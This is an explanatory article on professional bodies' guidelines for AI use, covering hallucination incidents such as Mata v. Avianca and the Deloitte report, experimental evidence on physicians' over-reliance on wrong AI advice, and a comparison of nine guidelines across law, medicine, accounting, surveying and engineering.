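# Guidelines for the use of AI in professional practice: disclosure, accountability and the prevention of over-reliance

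## What these guidelines are and why professional bodies write them

Guidelines on AI in professional practice are the rules, standards, opinions and advice that professional bodies issue on how their members may use artificial intelligence. A professional body, such as a law society, a medical council or an institute of chartered accountants, sets standards for the members of an occupation and can often discipline them. Lawyers, doctors, accountants, surveyors and consultants all now have AI guidelines. Some are binding standards, which members must follow or face possible discipline. Others are advisory guidance, which explains how members' existing duties apply to AI without adding new ones.

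### Why professions have rules of their own

Professions differ from other skilled work in three ways. Their members train for years in a body of knowledge that outsiders lack. They owe duties to their clients and also to people who don't pay them, as a lawyer does to the court and an auditor does to the investors who read the accounts. And a professional body can end a member's career for conduct that would only be considered bad service in another trade.

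Professional bodies set standards because clients cannot easily judge the work. Someone who loses a court case does not know whether a better lawyer would have won it, and a patient who recovers does not know whether the treatment was the cause. Economists call such services credence goods, meaning that buyers have to take their quality on trust even after paying, and professional standards give buyers grounds for that trust.

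Generative AI, which can write text on request, makes the quality of professional work even harder to judge. A careless memo used to look careless at least some of the time. AI systems write fluently whether or not the content is right, so clients and supervising partners can no longer tell much from a memo's presentation about how carefully it was prepared.

### The duties that AI touches

Most professional codes contain some version of five duties that long predate AI. Competence is the duty to have the knowledge and skill the work needs. It now extends to AI tools, so a doctor who reads an AI summary of the research has to know how such summaries fail. Confidentiality is the duty to keep clients' information secret. A tax adviser who pastes a client's accounts into a public chatbot gives them to the company that runs it, which may store them.

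Candour means honesty towards clients, courts and regulators. It plainly forbids presenting an invented source as real, but it is much less settled whether professionals must also disclose that AI helped with the work. Supervision makes a senior professional answerable for the work of juniors and assistants. An AI draft resembles a junior's draft in many ways, but an AI system has no professional licence that could be revoked. The duty to charge fair fees is harder to apply when a firm bills by the hour and a tool produces in ten minutes a document that used to take four hours.

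### What professionals use AI for

Estimates of how many lawyers use AI run from about half to nearly all. At the low end, the NALP Foundation (2026), which studies legal careers, surveyed 1,302 Americans who graduated from law school in 2022 and found that 48% used AI frequently or occasionally in their jobs, 30% rarely, and 22% never. Mach's *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022* (2026) reported that in a parallel survey of 409 Canadian graduates, 54% used AI regularly and 16% did not use it at all. At the high end, Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) drew on answers from more than 700 lawyers, and LexisNexis' *Scaling up* found that 94% of 543 UK legal professionals used AI in mid-2026.

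These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because counting the American graduates who "rarely" use AI as users gives 78%, which is close to Bloomberg Law's figure. LexisNexis sells AI tools to lawyers, which is a reason to treat its 94% as an upper limit. For someone drafting a guideline, the safest reading is that most lawyers have used AI at work and roughly half of the younger ones use it routinely.

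Much of this use is ordinary office work. The ABA Journal's *Early-career lawyers lean on AI every day, new NALP study finds* (2026) reports that 57% of the American graduates who used AI did legal research with it and 55% used it to compile and synthesise information. In Canadian law firms, 41% of users drafted documents with AI. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) also lists summarising files and long email chains among the uses.

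Doctors have moved nearly as fast. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 American physicians in January and February 2026. Its headline figure for professional use of AI is 81%, but that includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The share who reported at least one actual use was 72%, up from 48% in 2024. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the share two years before. About 30% used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. Reading and writing are therefore the main uses, but a wrong summary of the standard of care can affect a patient just as a wrong diagnosis can.

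In tax and audit firms, 81% of professionals use AI regularly, according to Thomson Reuters' *Actionable insights for tax and audit firm leaders*. Thomson Reuters sells such tools too, so the same caution applies. The same research found that 35% of these professionals use AI tools their firm has not authorised, which is probably a more useful figure for someone drafting guidelines. Law firms show a similar gap between practice and rules. LawSites' *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) reports an autumn 2025 survey in which nearly seven in ten legal professionals used generative AI, while most firms had no formal AI policy or training programme. Where an employer has no rules, a professional body's guidelines may be the only ones a practitioner has.

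The tools have also changed. Early guidelines were written for a person who types a question and reads the answer. As of the end of 2026, AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human input, complete work that would take a professional hours. Researchers have therefore lengthened their tests. *GDPval* (October 2025) compared AI's work with a human expert's on tasks from 44 occupations that took an expert seven hours on average. *APEX-Agents* (2026) has 480 tasks, written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers, that require an agent to move between files and software as an employee would. *DeliverBench* (November 2026) tests agents on whole projects, such as financial due diligence, contract drafting and drug safety reporting. Its 11 projects are divided into 150 subtasks, and in each project new documents and client feedback keep arriving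 after the agent has started.

A professional who receives the final package from such a project sees only the result of a long series of steps. If the agent misread a contract early on, every later document may agree with the misreading, and their consistency will look like evidence that the agent read the contract correctly.

### How reliance on AI goes wrong

A hallucination is invented content that an AI system presents as fact. A surveyor valuing a house might ask the system for recent sales nearby and receive several real ones, plus one for a house that does not exist.

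Over-reliance means accepting incorrect AI output when the professional could have found the error. For example, an accountant over-relies on a chatbot if they ask it for a filing deadline, get last year's date and pass it to the client without checking the tax authority's website. If no reasonable check would have exposed the mistake, the failure is the tool's rather than the professional's, and a guideline requiring more diligence will not help.

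Under-reliance, the opposite mistake, is rejecting or ignoring correct AI output. A doctor under-relies on AI when they dismiss a correct warning that two drugs interact because the last several warnings were trivial. Guidelines mention under-reliance much less often than over-reliance, though both can harm patients. A rule that makes every use of AI laborious may reduce over-reliance simply by teaching people to ignore good advice.

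Automation bias, one cause of over-reliance, is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and discount the evidence against it. For example, a lawyer reading a lease might notice a clause that lets the tenant leave early, then see that the AI summary lists no such clause and wrongly conclude that she misread the lease.

AI's uneven performance makes over-reliance harder to avoid. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, described AI abilities as "jagged", meaning that a system can do very well on a difficult task and fail on one that looks simpler. A human junior's success on hard work is fair evidence of competence on easy work, but that inference is weak for AI, so a tool's past successes can mislead the person using it.

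Professionals know about the danger in general terms. Among the UK lawyers whom LexisNexis surveyed, 83% were concerned about inaccurate output, up from 57% at the start of 2024, and 52% were concerned about becoming too reliant on AI. Adoption rose over the same period, so concern has evidently not stopped people from using the tools. A survey of opinions cannot show whether concern makes them check the output more carefully.

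### The events that prompted the guidelines

In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (Castel, 2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm for submitting court decisions that did not exist. He also ordered them to write to the real judges named as authors of the fake decisions. Many lawyers have since made the same mistake, but guidelines usually cite this case.

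Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had brought it too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had practised only in state courts and had to research a point of federal bankruptcy law he did not know. He used OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, which fabricated cases that supported his argument. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than twenty-five years, signed the filing that cited them. LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases.

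Castel's findings in the *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* include an unusually clear instance of automation bias. Schwartz knew of free websites where anyone can look up a decision by its citation. He looked for one of his cases, "Varghese", could not find it, and explained the failure away: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get." It is unclear from his testimony whether he searched before the first filing or before a later one that supplied the supposed text, but either way he presented the case to the court without disclosing the failed search.

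Retellings often omit that, after Avianca's counsel wrote on 15 March that they could not locate most of the cases, neither lawyer withdrew the filing and LoDuca lied to the court about a holiday to gain time. The truth began to emerge only on 25 May. Castel imposed sanctions because he found bad faith, and wrote that the record would look quite different if the two had told the truth early. He saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, provided that lawyers kept to their existing "gatekeeping role" and ensured that their filings were accurate.

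Two years later, a similar problem arose at Deloitte, one of the Big Four accounting and consulting firms. The firm had reviewed Australia's system for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations, on behalf of the employment department (DEWR), and delivered its report in July 2025. On 22 August, the *Australian Financial Review* reported that academics suspected AI use. A letter from Deloitte shows that it was discussing the article with the government three days later. A corrected version of the report appeared in September. DEWR's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) describes the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", but Senator Barbara Pocock, quoted in Fortune (2025), said Deloitte had misquoted a judge and cited references that did not exist.

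Deloitte refunded a little over A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive, though Pocock wanted a full refund. In a letter of apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) accepted responsibility for not following appropriate review and oversight processes. Deloitte had procedures that might have caught the errors, but its staff did not use them, so having written rules was not enough.

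More cases followed in 2026. AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial*, from the accountancy body ACCA, reports that EY Canada recalled a report in May after one investigation judged up to 60% of its references to be hallucinations. In June, similar problems emerged in a KPMG report on businesses' use of AI agents. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* says that GPTZero, which makes AI-text detection software, examined the report's 45 citations and found that only five pointed accurately to real sources. GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, and it inferred from the pattern of errors that AI had caused them. Stronger evidence that the content was wrong came from the organisations it described. According to People Matters, the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and Swiss Federal Railways all disputed what KPMG had written about their use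 of AI, and KPMG withdrew the report and began an internal review.

Outsiders (opposing counsel, academics and a detection company) exposed the errors in the New York, Australian and KPMG cases. Each had the skill and a reason to check, and most clients have neither. The errors were also the easiest kind to expose, since anyone can search for a reference and fail to find it. It is harder to notice that a real case does not support the argument, or that a plausible figure is wrong. EY Canada's report, for example, gave inconsistent figures. Its summary put the global market in loyalty points at more than US$200 billion, with 30% to 50% of that unused, but later pages put the unused points alone at more than US$200 billion. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how much incorrect AI output professionals pass on.

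New guidelines are useful partly because they are meant to prevent harm that existing rules address only afterwards. Castel applied Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which holds lawyers responsible for what they file. The rule fitted the case well, but by then the fake cases had already wasted the other side's and the court's time. The old duties are also vague where practitioners need help. A doctor can't tell from "be competent" how closely to read an AI-drafted discharge note, and an auditor can't tell how many of the four hundred figures an agent extracted should be traced back to the invoices. Professionals seem to want this kind of guidance. When the American Medical Association asked physicians which regulatory measures would increase their trust in AI, clear rules on liability ranked first.

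A professional body must first decide whether its guideline will bind members or only advise them, then which uses of AI it will cover and whether it will forbid any. The body must also decide when members have to tell clients or others about AI, who is accountable when the work is wrong, how much checking is enough, and what training members need. Finally, it must decide how to find out whether the guideline leads members to accept incorrect AI output less often.

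## How often professionals accept wrong AI output

In the most informative recent experiment, physicians who had the right answer gave it up about one time in three when an AI tool offered them a wrong one. Other published figures for the harm from wrong AI advice range from about 4% to about 80%. Much of that spread arises because researchers counted different things, so anyone who quotes one of these figures in a guideline needs to know what it is a percentage of.

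Real cases cannot show how often professionals accept wrong AI output. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, but nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many fabrications they caught before filing. Researchers therefore use experiments, in which they know which AI answers are wrong.

### Two rates and why average accuracy hides them

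In the usual design, a professional answers a question alone, then sees the AI's answer and may change their own. If the two answers agree, the AI has nothing to correct and no error to introduce. Over-reliance and under-reliance show up when they differ, and researchers measure them with separate rates:

- **Adoption rate of correct advice:** of the cases where the professional was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the professional switched to the AI's answer.
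- **Resistance rate to wrong advice:** of the cases where the professional was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the professional kept the right answer.

Ideally, the adoption rate and the resistance rate would both be 100%. A low adoption rate means under-reliance, and a low resistance rate means over-reliance. Research papers often call the two rates "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance", after a framework by Schemmer and colleagues.

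In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. After answering a question alone, the physician saw the answer from CORA, a tool that searches medical texts and cites passages from them. The physician judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. The researchers did not plant the tool's errors, and the invitation to take part did not mention that some of its answers would be wrong.

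Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The table sorts all 736 decisions by who was right at the start. The last two rows were calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

| Physician alone | AI tool | Decisions | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
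| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |

The adoption rate was 64.3% (110 of 171) and the resistance rate was 64.6% (31 of 48). Their similarity is a coincidence. Only 17 of the 23 harmful changes count as over-reliance. In the other six, the physician abandoned a correct answer that the tool had also given, so wrong advice cannot explain the change.

Average accuracy does not show how often physicians accepted the tool's wrong answers. The tool was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so a physician who copied every answer would have beaten the real physicians' 82.6%, with a resistance rate of zero. By average accuracy alone, total deference would be the best policy. That is a serious argument on questions like these, but total deference defeats the purpose of having a physician review the answers, which is to catch the tool's mistakes.

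The same 17 decisions make up 2.3% of all 736, which is how often this kind of harm occurred with this tool and these questions. They also make up 35.4% of the 48 decisions in which the physician could have resisted. This second rate matters more for a guideline that relies on human review, because it measures how often the physician failed as a safeguard when one was needed.

### Wrong answers that come with citations

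Whether physicians resisted the tool's wrong answers depended heavily on its citations. When they judged that no cited passage supported the wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92.0%). When they judged that at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23 (34.8%). The same tendency helped them when the tool was right, since they adopted its advice in 93 of 121 decisions (76.9%) with apparent support and in 17 of 50 (34.0%) without.

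No source could really have established a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians were misled by passages that covered the right disease or drug but lacked the specific evidence needed. Looking at a source is evidently a weaker safeguard than it sounds, since the physicians were misled even though the experiment made them rate every passage, with the relevant sentences highlighted, before they could give a final answer.

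However, the physicians' view of the citations was observed, not randomised. They rated the passages after seeing the tool's answer, so a physician who was already half persuaded may have read them more generously. Hard questions could also have produced both misread passages and changed answers. The numbers are also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% is wide (17.2% to 52.6%). An experiment by Ding and colleagues gives some support for a causal effect, because even randomly chosen citations raised people's trust in AI answers. But those participants were not experts, and they reported their trust without having to make a decision. Citations plausibly weaken resistance, but the experiment with physicians cannot prove that they do.

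### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026) reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. They planted mistakes in the tool's output rather than wait for it to make its own, which might have produced few.

All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as ordinary medical references. Half received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

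The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. Physicians given flawed advice also made the right first-choice diagnosis in fewer cases, 76.1% compared with 90.5%.

The 14.0-point loss is an average over six cases, and in three of them both groups were given sound advice. If the planted errors did harm only in the cases where they occurred, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. The effect on participants who read the wrong advice may have been even larger, because consulting ChatGPT was optional and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in both groups did so.

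There is also reason to discount the figure, because the comparison group had good AI advice. A stricter test of over-reliance would have given that group no advice. A physician who noticed and ignored every planted error would still have lacked the help the other group received, so some of the gap reflects lost benefit rather than over-reliance. The trial also does not yield a resistance rate, because nobody recorded what the physicians thought before they saw the advice.

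Physicians in this trial were still vulnerable to wrong AI output after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the training worked. The training might have halved the harm or made no difference.

### Estimates, and the danger of meeting the AI halfway

Many professional judgements are numbers, such as the value of a house or a company's provision for bad debts. In these cases, a professional can move their estimate part of the way towards wrong advice without accepting it.

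*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task after a two-week break with an AI's estimate available. In about 7% of assessments, wrong AI guidance led experts to abandon a correct judgement. Earlier medical studies had found rates between 6% and 11%. The 7% should be compared with the dermatology experiment's 2.3%, which is a share of all decisions. Comparing it with the 35.4% would wrongly suggest that pathologists are five times as careful as dermatologists.

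Researchers measure partial movement with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is how far they move from their first estimate towards the advice, where 0 means they ignored it and 1 means they adopted it completely. If a surveyor values a house at £400,000, sees an AI valuation of £500,000 and settles on £450,000, the weight is 50,000 ÷ 100,000, or 0.5. According to the research that Rosbach and colleagues review, people on average move about 30% of the way towards advice, while general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with AI support had an average weight of about 0.54. For the pathologists, the AI's estimate influenced the final figure nearly as much as their own first estimate did.

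If the tool's figure of £500,000 was badly wrong, the surveyor's compromise is too. Yet the file will show that the surveyor disagreed with the tool and used their own judgement, which is what most reviewers hope to see.

The largest published effects come from an older mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

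With wrong AI suggestions, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For moderately experienced radiologists it fell from 81.3% to 24.8%. For very experienced ones it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even they got more than half wrong. These shares include mammograms that the radiologists might have misread without AI, so they cannot be converted into resistance rates. The study also deliberately built the radiologists' trust in the suggestions before introducing wrong ones.

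### Why people follow wrong advice

Psychologists first described automation bias in aviation. The best-known explanation comes from Parasuraman and Manzey, whose 2010 review covered studies of pilots, medical staff and military operators. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished complacency from automation bias and argued that both arise from how people allocate attention.

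People have limited attention and give less of it to whatever a machine seems to be handling well. An accountant who has checked two hundred AI-extracted invoice figures and found them all correct will see close study of the next one as a waste of time needed for other work, and it usually is. This implies that as a tool becomes more reliable, people will watch it less closely and its remaining errors will get through more easily.

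Automation bias also appears when people have only one task, so competing demands don't fully explain it. Effort matters too. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Numerical judgements are also subject to anchoring, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974. The first figure people see pulls their own estimate towards it, even if the figure is irrelevant.

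Lee and Moray also found in 1992 that people tend to side with an automated system when they trust it more than they trust themselves. That can be sensible, since a junior who doubts their own reading of a scan may have good reason to. It goes wrong when fluent writing makes people trust the tool more than its accuracy justifies.

Some of the tendency to accept wrong AI output has little to do with AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice written by humans and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice significantly lowered the physicians' accuracy whichever label it carried. Junior professionals who defer to a mistaken partner make a similar error, and they did so long before chatbots existed.

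### Why the rates differ so widely

The form an error takes probably matters most for a guideline, because it determines how a professional must check the output. A simple search exposes an invented case but not a real case that the tool has misdescribed. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool gave a reasonable-sounding answer and cited a real case, but its description of the case was wrong. A lawyer can find that error only by reading the case, and people defer to the tool more often when checking takes more work.

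Experience offers only partial protection against wrong AI output. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, experienced radiologists rated more than twice the share of mammograms correctly as inexperienced ones, but still less than half. Among the pathologists, greater experience and confidence in their own unaided judgement were associated with less reliance on the AI, while greater confidence when using it was associated with more. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. Their confidence did not track whether the AI was right, so confidence is a poor guide to whether AI output needs checking.

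The results also depend on whom researchers recruit. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none had tested experts on tasks from their own field. Five of the nine had used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. The evidence was much weaker in the few studies that found automation bias among experts doing familiar work. The radiologists are an exception, so expertise and a familiar task don't guarantee resistance to automation bias.

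*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) makes a similar comparison between cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and the general public. Cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of trials and members of the public in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. These percentages look small beside the medical figures partly because they are shares of all trials.

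Time pressure has an inconsistent effect. It did not make the pathologists abandon right answers more often, but when they did so under time pressure, their final estimates were further from the truth. Some earlier studies found more reliance under time pressure, and others found less.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, concludes that AI explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. This fits what happened with the dermatologists' citations, since a plausible reason persuades people of wrong answers as well as right ones.

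### Lawyers and auditors

Nearly all of this evidence comes from medicine. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate legal AI, found few evaluations, and those tested the tools rather than how much lawyers rely on them.

The closest legal experiments used students. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) assigned upper-level law students to work with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, with Vincent AI, which draws on a database of legal sources, or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. But *Ready for Primetime*, a press release from vLex, the company behind Vincent AI, quotes the researchers' finding of 11 hallucinations in the work done with o1-preview. The students had accepted those 11, but the count doesn't include any they noticed and removed, so it can't be used to calculate the share of hallucinations they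 caught.

Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes another trial, in which about 100 law students wrote a legal memo without AI and then revised it with AI. Weaker drafts often improved, while stronger ones sometimes got worse. It looks as though some students relied too much on the AI and accepted changes that weakened a good analysis. Part of the decline may be chance, because a very high first score usually includes some luck. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* reports that the students had only 20 minutes for the revision. They were also working in an unfamiliar area of law, and a specialist might have been better at rejecting harmful changes.

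The best experiments on auditors concern the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice. Moone (2026), in *Study*, reports on two experiments in which highly experienced auditors in the Netherlands received good advice from specialists who had relied heavily on AI to produce it. Before the audit task, some wrote about their weakest professional skill and others about their strongest. Those who wrote about a weakness were more likely to discount the advice severely. The researchers think that the emphasis on AI skills makes experienced auditors feel inadequate, and that they protect themselves by dismissing what AI produces.

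In the experiment, auditors who distrusted the AI and discounted its advice accepted more of management's aggressive estimates, according to the researchers' article for ICPAS (2026), the Illinois accountants' society. The advice was good and would have given them grounds to challenge the client.

Physicians have failed to use good advice in the same way. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which the AI alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians working without it, but physicians who had access to it scored barely higher than those who didn't. A guideline based only on the resistance rate would miss this problem.

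The studies of auditors and law students were not designed in a way that would yield a resistance rate. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose experiments on whether automation lowers auditors' motivation and then the quality of their judgement on the next task, but they have no results yet. For now, a professional body for lawyers or accountants that wants a figure must use one from medicine and say that it has done so.

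### From written cases to daily practice

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most of the randomised evidence on physicians comes from static written cases. Real practice differs from these cases in ways that could make over-reliance more or less common.

Professionals at work can ask a colleague, order another test or return to the question the next day, and they know they may have to answer for the result. The dermatologists in the experiment had instructions not to consult anyone or anything else, and they faced no consequences for being wrong. But the experiment also made them commit to their own answer before they saw the tool's. Few professionals do that when they are busy, and without a view of their own they have nothing to defend against the tool's answer.

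Many experiments also include more errors than a good tool would make. The radiologists saw wrong suggestions in 30% of the main set of cases, and half of the cases in the flawed-advice group of the Pakistani trial contained errors. One can estimate how often over-reliance will occur in practice by multiplying three shares: how often the tool is wrong, how often the professional would have been right in those cases, and how often the professional then accepts the wrong answer. For the dermatologists this is 12.5% × 52.2% × 35.4%, or the 2.3% given earlier.

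The tool in that experiment ran on Llama 4 Scout, a model well behind those professionals use at the end of 2026. When Chanda and colleagues ran the same tool on GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, it answered 93.0% of a larger set of questions correctly. An error rate of 7% would bring the result down to about 1.3% if the other two shares stayed the same, but they might not. If the attention account is right, people will check a better tool less carefully, and the remaining errors are likely to be the hardest to see.

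There is little evidence from real workplaces, and most of it comes from courts. *Man and machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and AI advice, found that decision aids had modest effects, or none, on real bail and sentencing decisions. This is a reason to doubt that professionals simply follow AI advice.

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned access to an AI assistant among 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan. Districts where more judges had both the assistant and training tailored to it resolved more cases, and appeals fell slightly. This is reassuring about the overall quality of the judgments, but appeals are an imprecise measure of over-reliance because a litigant has to notice the error, believe that it changed the outcome and have the money to appeal.

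AI agents make reliance even harder to measure. A professional who delegates a whole due diligence report to an agent never works out a first answer, so researchers have nothing to compare with the final one and neither reliance rate applies. They would have to plant errors in the finished report and count how many the reviewers find.

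## What existing guidelines have in common and where they differ

Existing AI guidelines agree that professionals are responsible for their work whatever tools they used. The guidelines differ much more on when to tell the client about AI use, how to check the output and what to record, and some never mention over-reliance.

The table below compares nine texts from eight fields. For lawyers, it includes the American Bar Association's (ABA) Formal Opinion 512 of 29 July 2024. The opinion applies existing duties, including those on competence and fees, to generative AI, according to Robinson+Cole's *American Bar Association Issues Formal Opinion on Use of Generative AI Tools*. Surveyors have a standard from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025). Management consultants have the *Code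 of Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence for the Management Consulting Profession* (2026) from ICMCI, the international council of consulting institutes.

Two texts concern accountants and tax advisers. The first is the code of ethics written by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), on which many national bodies base their own. The second is guidance on AI in tax work shared by seven UK bodies, including ACCA, which published it as *Topical guidance covering the application of PCRT* (2026).

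Medicine also has two guidelines. The Joint Commission, an American hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) wrote *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* for healthcare organisations. The Medical Council of New Zealand, a regulator, advises individual doctors in *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026). The last two guidelines are the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Guidance for AI in the Professional Practice of Health Service Psychology* (2025) and *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), from the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors.

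| Guideline | Date | Binding or advisory | Disclosure to clients or patients | Named responsible person | Required checking | Training | Over-reliance mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA Opinion 512 | July 2024 | Advisory | Depends on the use | No | Depends on tool and task | Supervisors see that staff are trained | Warns against uncritical reliance |
| RICS | Sept 2025, effective March 2026 | Binding | In writing and in advance, for material uses | Yes, for each written reliability decision | Written reliability decision, or dip samples at high volume | At least yearly | No, but warns of "complacency" |
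| ICMCI | May 2026 | Binding on certified consultants | When AI contributes materially | No | Review all output and verify facts, calculations and citations | Firms train, consultants keep up their AI literacy | Yes, and automation bias |
| UK tax bodies (ACCA copy) | Jan 2026 | Advisory, under a binding code | To be considered | No | Risk-based, including whether cited law exists | For any tool staff use | Automation bias |
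| IESBA Code | Technology changes effective Dec 2024 | Binding through national bodies | Limits of the service, not AI use as such | No | Judge whether output suits its purpose | General duty to stay competent | Automation bias |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Sept 2025 | Advisory | Where appropriate, when AI directly affects care | A lead for the whole organisation | Monitor how the tool performs | Specific to each role | Yes, as a general risk |
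| Medical Council of New Zealand | March 2026 | Advisory, though it often uses "must" | Yes, and explicitly for high-risk uses | No | Any output, as far as reasonably practicable | Encouraged | No |
| American Psychological Association | June 2025 | Advisory | Through informed consent | No | Evaluate output critically before use | Maintain competence | Warns against blind reliance |
| North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors | 2025 | Advisory, explaining binding duties | — | The licensee in charge of the work | Control from data inputs to final product | — | — |

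Dashes mark points not compared.

### What the guidelines agree on

The wording on responsibility hardly varies between fields. Engineers in North Carolina keep "complete responsibility for the work, regardless of the degree of AI assistance". The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmacy regulator publishes AI position statement* (2026) reports that pharmacists in Britain remain "personally accountable". ICMCI tells consultants that they are as responsible for AI output they deliver as they would be if people had done all the work.

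Most bodies also tell members to protect confidential information, learn what the tool does badly, and use AI to support their judgement rather than replace it. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) makes the last point to engineers, and the Medical Council of New Zealand gives doctors similar advice.

The guidelines agree easily on these duties because members already had them. The UK's General Medical Council, for example, has no separate AI standard. In *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, it explains how doctors should apply its general standards. Since 2024, those standards have listed software and digital tools among the devices whose dangerous failures doctors must report. The Council also says that the people who create, test and update a tool remain responsible for that work.

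A statement about responsibility establishes who is accountable for an error but does little to help anyone find it. For example, a doctor can accept full responsibility for a discharge note and still miss a wrong dose in it. Anyone drafting new guidelines can safely take the responsibility statement from almost any existing set and spend the time saved on the parts where existing guidelines differ.

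### Rules for people and rules for organisations

The guidelines differ most in whom they address. The Medical Council of New Zealand tells individual doctors to use AI only where they are competent to interpret its output for the patient they are treating. The Joint Commission and CHAI, in guidance issued on 17 September 2025 (Duane Morris, *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance*, 2025), tell hospitals to appoint someone to lead their use of AI, question suppliers about testing, and keep monitoring tools after installation. They also advise hospitals to check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork.

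Each approach covers something the other can't. A single doctor sees too few cases to notice that a tool has become less accurate for older patients since its last update. A hospital can, but its monitoring won't show whether a tired doctor read a particular summary. RICS covers both, with registers and policies for firms and a named surveyor for each reliability decision, but this requires much more paperwork.

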